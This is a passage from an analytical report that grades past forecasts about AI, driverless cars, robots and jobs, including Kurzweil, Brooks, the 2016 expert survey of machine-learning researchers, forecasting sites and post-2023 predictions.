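Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of the predictions for 2019, 52% were plainly false, and the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. The volunteers all agreed on only five predictions, which were false and nearly all about virtual reality, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images.

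Luu thinks even this is too generous. About 12% of the votes were "true", but that includes votes for statements on which the volunteers were evenly split, so it overstates how many predictions were judged to have come true. When Luu averaged the votes for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

Only 32 statements averaged 4.5 or more, which rounds to "false", so about two thirds fell between clear success and clear failure. The 3% is a fair count of clear successes, but the other 97% were not all clear failures. *Assessing Kurzweil*, on the 2009 predictions, suggests that so many fell in between partly because charitable readers tend to accept a vague prediction as basically true.

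Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about the direction and about ten years early. His language predictions were sometimes right about the direction, but some were more than ten years early. He expected phones that translate between callers in the early 2000s. Luu marked that wrong in 2022 and added that translation still worked poorly. In 2024, Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people speak, about 20 years later than Kurzweil predicted. The defence fails completely for life expectancy, which is nowhere near rising by a year every year.

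The much-quoted 86% figure is Kurzweil's own claim, according to Luu. Peter Diamandis, who repeated it, had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the university charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on fast-improving technologies, and its business depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

### What the better forecasters did

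Luu compared the futurists with people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine scorable predictions about the software industry in 2004 and got about half right. Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that gave no dates but described accurately and in detail how important the internet would become. Yegge and the Microsoft leaders knew their subjects thoroughly and went back over their mistakes, while the futurists often misunderstood the technology even when they guessed right. Yegge thought readers had been too generous about his score.

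Luu chose the good forecasters from memory, so they were already known for having been right, and the comparison can't prove that their methods caused their success. Knowledge alone is not enough to forecast well. The car executives had plenty of it, and so did Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

Refusing to predict seems to help at least as much. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. He has also been lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. In 2018 Brooks almost predicted that Bitcoin, then worth about $14,000, would fall to $200, but he dropped the idea because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. The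 price has not fallen below $3,000 since.

Luu notes that someone who bets as cautiously as Caplan will never announce a big change until it is nearly certain. In 2018, neither Caplan's method nor Brooks's "no earlier than" dates would have given anyone reason to prepare for ChatGPT.

Forecasters who state probabilities and check their results can make bolder claims and still be honest about them. Spencer Greenberg, who co-wrote the Musk audit, has logged 149 predictions about everyday matters with an average confidence of 71%, and 67% came true. The gap between his confidence and his results was four points, compared with 34 for Musk, though Greenberg's questions were easier. Luu warns that a probability helps only when it comes from real knowledge of the subject, and that a precise one makes a guess look better than it is.

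The table omits Brooks's 11 other claims on these subjects, which fall due from 2030 onwards.

| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | 2018 | Technical press reports the limits of deep learning | By 2018 | Common that year | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Popular press starts saying that the deep-learning era is over | By 2020 | Some sceptical stories; no rule for how many count | Too vague to score |
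| Brooks | 2018 | Investors want more than deep learning applied to a new field | No earlier than 2021 | No measure | Too vague to score |
| Brooks | 2018 | Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | None | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo in Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 | Too vague to score |
| Brooks | 2018 | Press and researchers stop judging AI by whether it can pass for human in conversation | No earlier than 2022 | Press still used the test in 2022 | Met |
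| Brooks | 2018 | "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023 | None; language models are deep learning | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | By 2027 | None so far | Not yet due |
| Brooks | 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a fluent conversational agent with long-term context | No earlier than 2023 | None that met both conditions | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Such agents in use | By 2025 | ChatGPT with memory, 2024–25 | Met |
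| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless package-delivery vehicles in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2023 | Nuro's pizza deliveries in Houston, April 2021 | Too vague to score |
| Brooks | 2018 | Profitable, people-free garage where cars park themselves | No earlier than 2023 | Stuttgart system approved in 2022, but people use the garage | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and drive close together | No earlier than 2024 | None | Met |
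| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo in three cities, with no such dual use | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot taking a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | 2019 video ends at the front step | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None | Met |
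| Brooks | 2018 | Major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027 | None by December 2026 | Met |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Brooks | 2018 | Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | None so far | Not yet due |
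| Brooks | 2018 | Parcel robots that deliver inside the front door in use | No earlier than 2028 | None so far | Not yet due |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo open to everyone in San Francisco, June 2024 | Missed |

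## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting sites from the same years

Greenberg could check his calibration because he wrote down a probability each time. Hardly any of the consultancies, insurers and carmakers did, but two other groups gave probabilities about AI in the same years. Machine-learning researchers answered a large survey in 2016, and members of the public made forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. The dates the researchers predicted were far too late for mathematics, several years too late for much of language and coding, and too early for robots that handle objects.

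### How the 2016 survey worked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with about 4,500 for a sample of those who didn't reply, and were slightly more junior, but the two groups came from similar regions.

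The survey covered 32 tasks. Each person estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, so each task had between 24 and 52 answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so the answers were forecasts of capability.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points linking years to probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using a family of curves (the gamma distribution) that start at zero and rise towards 100%. They then averaged the curves:

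$$F(t) = \frac{F_1(t) + F_2(t) + \dots + F_N(t)}{N}$$

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that the task is feasible within *t* years, and *N* is the number of people. The 50% date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose one respondent is sure that a task will take less than 10 years, another is sure it will take at least 100, and a third thinks it has an even chance within 30. Their probabilities for 30 years are 100%, 0% and 50%, which average 50%, so the combined forecast gives the task an even chance within 30 years. Averaging 10, 100 and 30 years instead would give about 47 years, because the most extreme answer would count for more.

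### Tasks and occupations

The survey's most quoted result was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group answered a similar question about every *occupation* and gave an even chance by 2138, 122 years away.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the forecast date for machines doing every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. The gap was even wider under one version of the question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median chance within 20 years of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

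People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, add that the word "occupation" may suggest physical work, or that some people may have answered about adoption although the question told them not to. Whatever the cause, the date moved by 77 years when the wording changed, so the 2061 figure deserves little weight.

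The form of the question also affected forecasts for narrow tasks, though less. Respondents asked for years gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good high-school essay within seven years, while those asked for probabilities gave it only a 25% chance within ten.

### Language and coding

Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts were too late for most tasks involving text. They gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2024, but it could do so in 2021. The even-chance date for transcribing accented speech in a noisy place was also 2024, but software could do it by 2022. AI could translate as well as an untrained bilingual person at about the forecast date, 2024.

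The essay milestone shows how much the results depend on the grader and on which half of the survey one uses. Levermore (2023) judged in February of that year that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, not including the essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published that June, used three judges, who accepted the same ten and added the essay. OpenAI had released GPT-4 between the two assessments.

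Alexander called the forecast for essays exactly right based on the survey's date of 2023, which comes only from the respondents who gave years. The combined date was 2026, three years too late. Alexander found that the experts' forecasts were too early about as often as too late, but measured against the combined dates, almost every milestone he accepted came on time or early.

### Mathematics

The Putnam competition is an annual exam for North American undergraduates, so hard that the typical score is close to zero. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of matching its best entrants by 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The start-up Axiom's system then solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 exam.

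The surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems fit for top journals by 2059. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a long-standing conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. An internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI had refuted the same conjecture, and both companies published several more major results that autumn. These results meet both conditions, so the forecast was 33 years too late.

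A month later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checks such proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about solving such a problem, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. That question specified no further human input, but Alpöge guided the early part of the proof, so the 3-SAT result matches its wording better.

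### Robots, trucks and Go

The researchers' forecasts for two physical tasks were too early. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by 2022, and to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by 2024. Neither has happened. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes since 2024, but Robohub still described folding as difficult in October 2026.

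Running is the exception. The researchers surveyed gave a two-legged robot an even chance of beating the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets by 2028. In April 2026 a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, about seven minutes faster than the human record. Running requires strong motors and balance, but it doesn't require handling soft objects that lie differently each time, as folding shirts does.

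The survey's date for truck driving is 2027, a year from now. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The survey asked when machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply, and nobody has shown that they can. The forecast will probably be a few years too early, a much smaller error than that of the executives who promised driverless cars for 2020 or 2021.

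AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by the time of the survey, so the researchers considered a harder test, in which a program learns from only as many games as a top human plays, about 50,000. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. The researchers' forecast for this milestone was 2034. No lab is known to have reached it, perhaps because few have tried. The definition of "feasible" makes such a milestone hard to score, because a lab might be able to reach it but have no reason to try.

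### Calibration from 50% dates

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 50% chance of happening by certain dates, about half of them should happen by then, so a perfect record would suggest that the forecasts were too cautious. Seven of the 12 milestones in the table below had dates up to 2026, and AI reached five of them on time.

Adding milestones with later dates to that count biases it upwards, because those met early, such as Putnam, already count as successes, while those that will be late can't yet count as failures. Including the Putnam, theorem and race milestones, for example, raises the score to eight out of ten. A fairer method is to pick one day and compare the number of milestones expected by then with the number met.

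Levermore did this for early 2023, using the respondents who gave years. Their chances added up to about nine milestones, and he counted ten. The Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times nearer or further away.

The predictions from the other half of the respondents could be checked in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The median chances that AI Impacts published for the 32 tasks add up to about 13 expected successes. AI had achieved at least 16: the 11 accepted by Alexander's judges, plus translation, reading aloud, recognising an object from one picture, the Putnam competition and the race. The expected total was fairly close, but the chances were too high for some tasks and too low for others.

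| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Expected by mid-2026 | Met by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, speech and simple code | 8 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Physical work and running | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |

The researchers gave laundry folding a 55% chance and the school essay 25%. Their most confident forecast was a 90% chance that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which it had not done by the time Alexander wrote. If the other 16 tasks count as not met, the Brier score is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Some of the 16 are debatable. For example, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on 57 Atari games in 2020, but neither Levermore nor Alexander counted the Atari milestone as met.

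The eight tasks in the first row are weaker evidence that the researchers were badly calibrated about language than they seem, because most of them became possible through one development, large language models, which can write essays, answer questions and produce code. If the tasks were independent, the chance of all eight coming true would be the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 500. If they all depended on the same breakthrough, it could be as high as 25%, the probability of the least likely task. One survey therefore provides perhaps three or four independent tests, however many questions it contains.

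The survey also provides little evidence of any individual's calibration, since each person answered questions about only four tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee included separate calibration questions in their 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

### How the dates moved

A 2019 survey by an overlapping team found little change in the long-range forecast. Respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 when the team reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change that size could be chance in so small a group. Forecasts for 13 of 18 near-term milestones moved earlier, and the date for the Putnam mathematics competition came forward by about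 29 years.

AI Impacts repeated the original survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions.

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and by 13 years in the following year, when ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider group hadn't noticeably changed the answers.

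Respondents in the 2022 round predicted near-term tasks badly. They thought AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

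Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but solvable may say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. That habit would move the predicted date back six years between the two surveys, while real forecasting would leave it about the same. The typical date moved back three. This also weakens the praise for the 2016 survey, because people who habitually said "seven years" would have been right about tasks that language models solved about seven years later.

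Even in 2023, the researchers expected AI to take another 22 years to prove publishable theorems. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one about a year later. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when its *FAQ* appeared in October 2025.

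### What the forecasting sites expected

On 31 December 2015, weeks after Musk predicted complete autonomy in about two years, the Metaculus user zavaindar (2015) posted much the same prediction as a question, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* The 198 forecasters gave it a 35% chance, and it resolved as "no" in January 2018. Their squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.64 for someone who had been 80% sure that the cars would come. Still, 35% looks high for something that has not happened nine years later.

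Metaculus' *Prototype self-flying taxi in 2017?* drew 85 forecasters, who gave it a 12% chance, and it also resolved "no". *Between 8 March and 31 December 2019, how many accidents* (2019), on Good Judgment's public site, Good Judgment Open, asked about deaths involving self-driving vehicles in the United States. The crowd gave a 94% chance that there would be none, and there were none. However, that was the final forecast, and people who answer shortly before a question closes have less left to predict.

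These crowds did better than the car executives, but the answer to all three questions was no, so anyone who had always said "no" with certainty would have scored perfectly. The sites also preferred short-term questions. Wharton's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018), for example, asked whether a big carmaker would set a date within a year for selling only electric or hybrid cars. Its organisers resolved every question soon after the contest ended so that forecasters could learn from the results, whereas the carmakers' customers had to wait five years to see how the carmakers' predictions turned out.

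The crowd's longer-range forecast looks worse. Anthony (2017), in *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US*, asked when half of new cars would be fully autonomous, and the crowd's estimate is December 2031. No such car is on sale to private buyers in late 2026, so this is almost certainly too early. The crowd had discounted the hype in its short-range forecasts but accepted much of it in this long-range one.

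The best evidence on AI questions in general is mixed. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points on the scoring scale) than on all questions (1.25). AI questions also attracted fewer people. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, the median AI question had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, against 39 for other questions.

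In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress, due to resolve between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. It describes an earlier study of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Researchers made the opposite error on language and mathematics, probably partly because few questions on the forecasting sites ran long enough to include a breakthrough.

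In the table, a chance below 50% on a forecasting site counts as a forecast that the event would not happen.

| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zavaindar's question on Metaculus | 2015–16 | No fully autonomous cars (35% chance of them) | 2018 | None | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Met |
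| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | None; slip 4 years so far | Missed |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI transcribes speech as well as a typical human | 2024 | 2022 | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI translates as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2024 | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI writes simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | Met |
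| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Robot assembles any LEGO set | 2024 | None; slip 2 years so far | Missed |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI writes a high-school essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Machines can do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Limited driverless freight | Not yet due |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Two-legged robot beats the fastest humans over 5 km | 2028 | April 2026 | Met |
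| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI beats the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | No known system | Not yet due |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI routinely proves theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 | Met |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | Not so far | Not yet due |
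| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2138 | Not so far | Not yet due |
| Metaculus | By 2017 | No prototype self-flying taxi (12% chance of one) | 2017 | Resolved "no" | Met |
| Anthony's question on Metaculus | 2017–20 | Half of new US cars fully autonomous | 2031 | None on sale to private buyers | Not yet due |
| Good Judgment Open | 2019 | No fatal US accident involving a self-driving vehicle (94%) | 2019 | None | Met |

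## Forecasts made since 2023 by the same kinds of source

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the firms and executives whose predicted dates had passed gave new ones. Too few of the new dates have arrived to calculate a fair success rate, but the forecasts about jobs, cars and robots resemble the earlier ones in wording and early results. Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do and how much money AI companies would earn have mostly been too low.

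### New dates for lost jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecast that 170 million jobs would appear and 92 million would disappear by 2030. The Forum still surveys large employers and scales up their answers, this time from about 1,000 companies with 14 million workers to some 1.2 billion jobs, or about 85 jobs for each worker at those companies. In 2018 the Forum wrote that jobs "may" emerge, but in 2025 it described the new roles as "set to be created".

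| Edition | Due | Jobs created (millions) | Jobs lost (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 2 | 7.1 | −5.1 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 |

The Forum's net jobs forecast has changed sign three times in five editions. Some of the swings come from differences in how many jobs each edition covers (about 673 million in 2023), but even as a share of those jobs, the forecast went from a 2% loss in 2023 to a 7% gain in 2025. The 2025 figures again cover every cause of job change, and the Forum linked only about 20 million of the 262 million gains and losses to AI and information processing. Nobody counts the jobs that AI creates or eliminates, so this forecast is as hard to check as the earlier ones.

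McKinsey estimated in 2023 that AI could automate up to 30% of US working hours by 2030. The hedges "could" and "up to" had also made its older claims impossible to score. In November 2025 it added that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours. Its worldwide figure was already about half in 2017, before language models could write an essay. Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Its more useful 2025 estimate was that 6 to 7% of US workers would lose their jobs over about ten years if companies adopted AI widely, with a range of 3 to 14%.

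Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the starkest warning. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Nearly a third of the five years has passed without any such rise in unemployment. The weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs is consistent with the warning, and Amodei chose a narrower target than Sondergaard or Kai-Fu Lee had. But because he said only that AI "could" have these effects, the forecast can't be graded. The warning also promotes Anthropic's product by implying that it is highly capable, so it isn't a statement against the company's interest.

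### Robotaxis and humanoids

Musk's target dates for self-driving cars have stayed about a year away. In May 2025 he predicted that hundreds of thousands of Teslas would be driving themselves in the United States by the end of 2026. That July he said Tesla's ride service would probably reach half the US population by December. In December the service ran in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 3% of Americans live, and Tesla still had an employee in nearly every car. At Davos in January 2026 he said he expected robotaxis to be "very, very widespread" in the country by the end of the year, which is harder to check than his 2019 forecast of a million cars.

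Waymo's targets have become smaller. In 2018 it and Jaguar described a potential million trips a day, and in early 2026 Waymo aimed for a million a week by December. It was giving about half a million a week in November, so it will probably miss the newer target by a factor of two, whereas the 2018 figure was about fourteen times the November rate. It beat its goal of ten cities. The World Economic Forum wrote *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) with BCG, which had earlier forecast mass adoption in the 2020s. The paper acknowledged that such forecasts had been made and projected a more gradual path because of technical, operational and regulatory obstacles.

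Banks now publish forecasts for humanoid robots like those IHS published for self-driving cars. In early 2024 Goldman Sachs predicted shipments of about 250,000 humanoids in 2030 and a $38 billion market in 2035, six times the market it had forecast little more than a year earlier. IHS had also raised its long-range forecast sharply, just before carmakers began to miss their target dates. Bank of America expects a million humanoids to ship in 2030. If 18,000 shipped in 2025, the highest estimate, shipments would have to grow 69% a year to reach Goldman's figure and 123% a year to reach Bank of America's. By comparison, sales of household robots, nearly all of them cleaning robots that already worked, grew by about 44% a year between 2017 and 2020.

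Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. That is more cautious about the next decade, but nobody can check the 2050 figure for another 24 years.

In January 2025, Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand of its Optimus humanoid robots that year and have them doing useful work by December. A year later he told investors that Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in any material way. SoftBank put its Pepper robot on sale only four months late, but it had promised a launch rather than useful work.

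### Forecasts that were too low

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes the opposite error. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel that also included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records in predicting world events. In October 2026 he compared forecasts from these groups and from AI company leaders with what happened over 18 months.

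| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
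| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales expressed as a yearly total. Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was further off than the table shows. Forecasts by superforecasters and the public were the furthest below the outcomes. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low.

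Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But AI progress overall had run at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario.

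This review is by one person, who is partly grading his own work. He made only five formal forecasts on the panel. Three fell inside his stated range, and the other two were much too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Leaders' predictions did much worse in another count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent claims, had settled five by September and marked one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,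 about AI agents joining the workforce, though Altman had said only that they "may". Five claims chosen for their prominence can't settle much, but much of the disagreement with Todd arises because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's review treats it as a small error.

Larger studies support Todd on capability. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the AI results that occurred on four tests, and specialists had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

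The Institute's later panel also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the typical expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, because 33% was only 5 problems out of 15 and weaker models had between them already solved three.

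Almost all the forecasts for mathematics were far too slow. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers typically expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054, four years later than the 2023 survey's date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or give substantial help, by 2040. Todd gave this a 7% chance by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

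People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024. Most found the survey through X or a newsletter, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on open-ended machine-learning tasks (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual, where 1 is the human standard), but they underestimated the best model's score on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when it was 82%.

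The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion, an outcome ratio of 1.9. They also overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, a ratio of 0.3.

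### Why the two records differ

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve, though they expect models to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, even if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials take years because regulators require them and the drugs may be dangerous, so trials would have to change as well. Two of the three had made the stronger claim, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

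In the 2022 tournament, the same kinds of forecaster answered questions about software and heavy industry. They underestimated AI's test scores and greatly overestimated the spread of climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the difference between AI forecasts and driverless-car forecasts can't be explained only by who made them.

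Kapoor and colleagues give a second reason. The tests on which AI has beaten forecasts have answers that can be checked automatically, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The mathematics results are consistent with this. Finding a new proof takes originality, but a computer can check whether the proof works, which gives a model constant feedback that it wouldn't get from managing a hospital ward.

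Revenue fits this account poorly, because it measures use, and even the forecasters who expected the fastest progress predicted only half the actual figure. Two facts reduce the conflict. A worker can start using a chatbot with a subscription and a web browser, so selling one requires no factory, driving permit or new staffing plan. And $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so revenue can far exceed forecasts while employment barely changes. The forecasts that are slow to come true are those that depend on hardware, regulators or a reorganised workplace.

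Other researchers think AI itself will shorten these delays. METR (2025), a group that measures AI abilities, wrote that if recent trends continue, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, according to Understanding AI's summary, AI systems rapidly improve themselves and cause an extreme acceleration in science and economic growth.

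Automated research would mostly speed up capabilities, though, which have not been the bottleneck for robotaxis or radiology software. The argument is stronger for office work, where no regulator has to approve the change. New companies could also bypass old ones that adapt slowly. The typical expert on the Institute's panel gives a 50% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032, and a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

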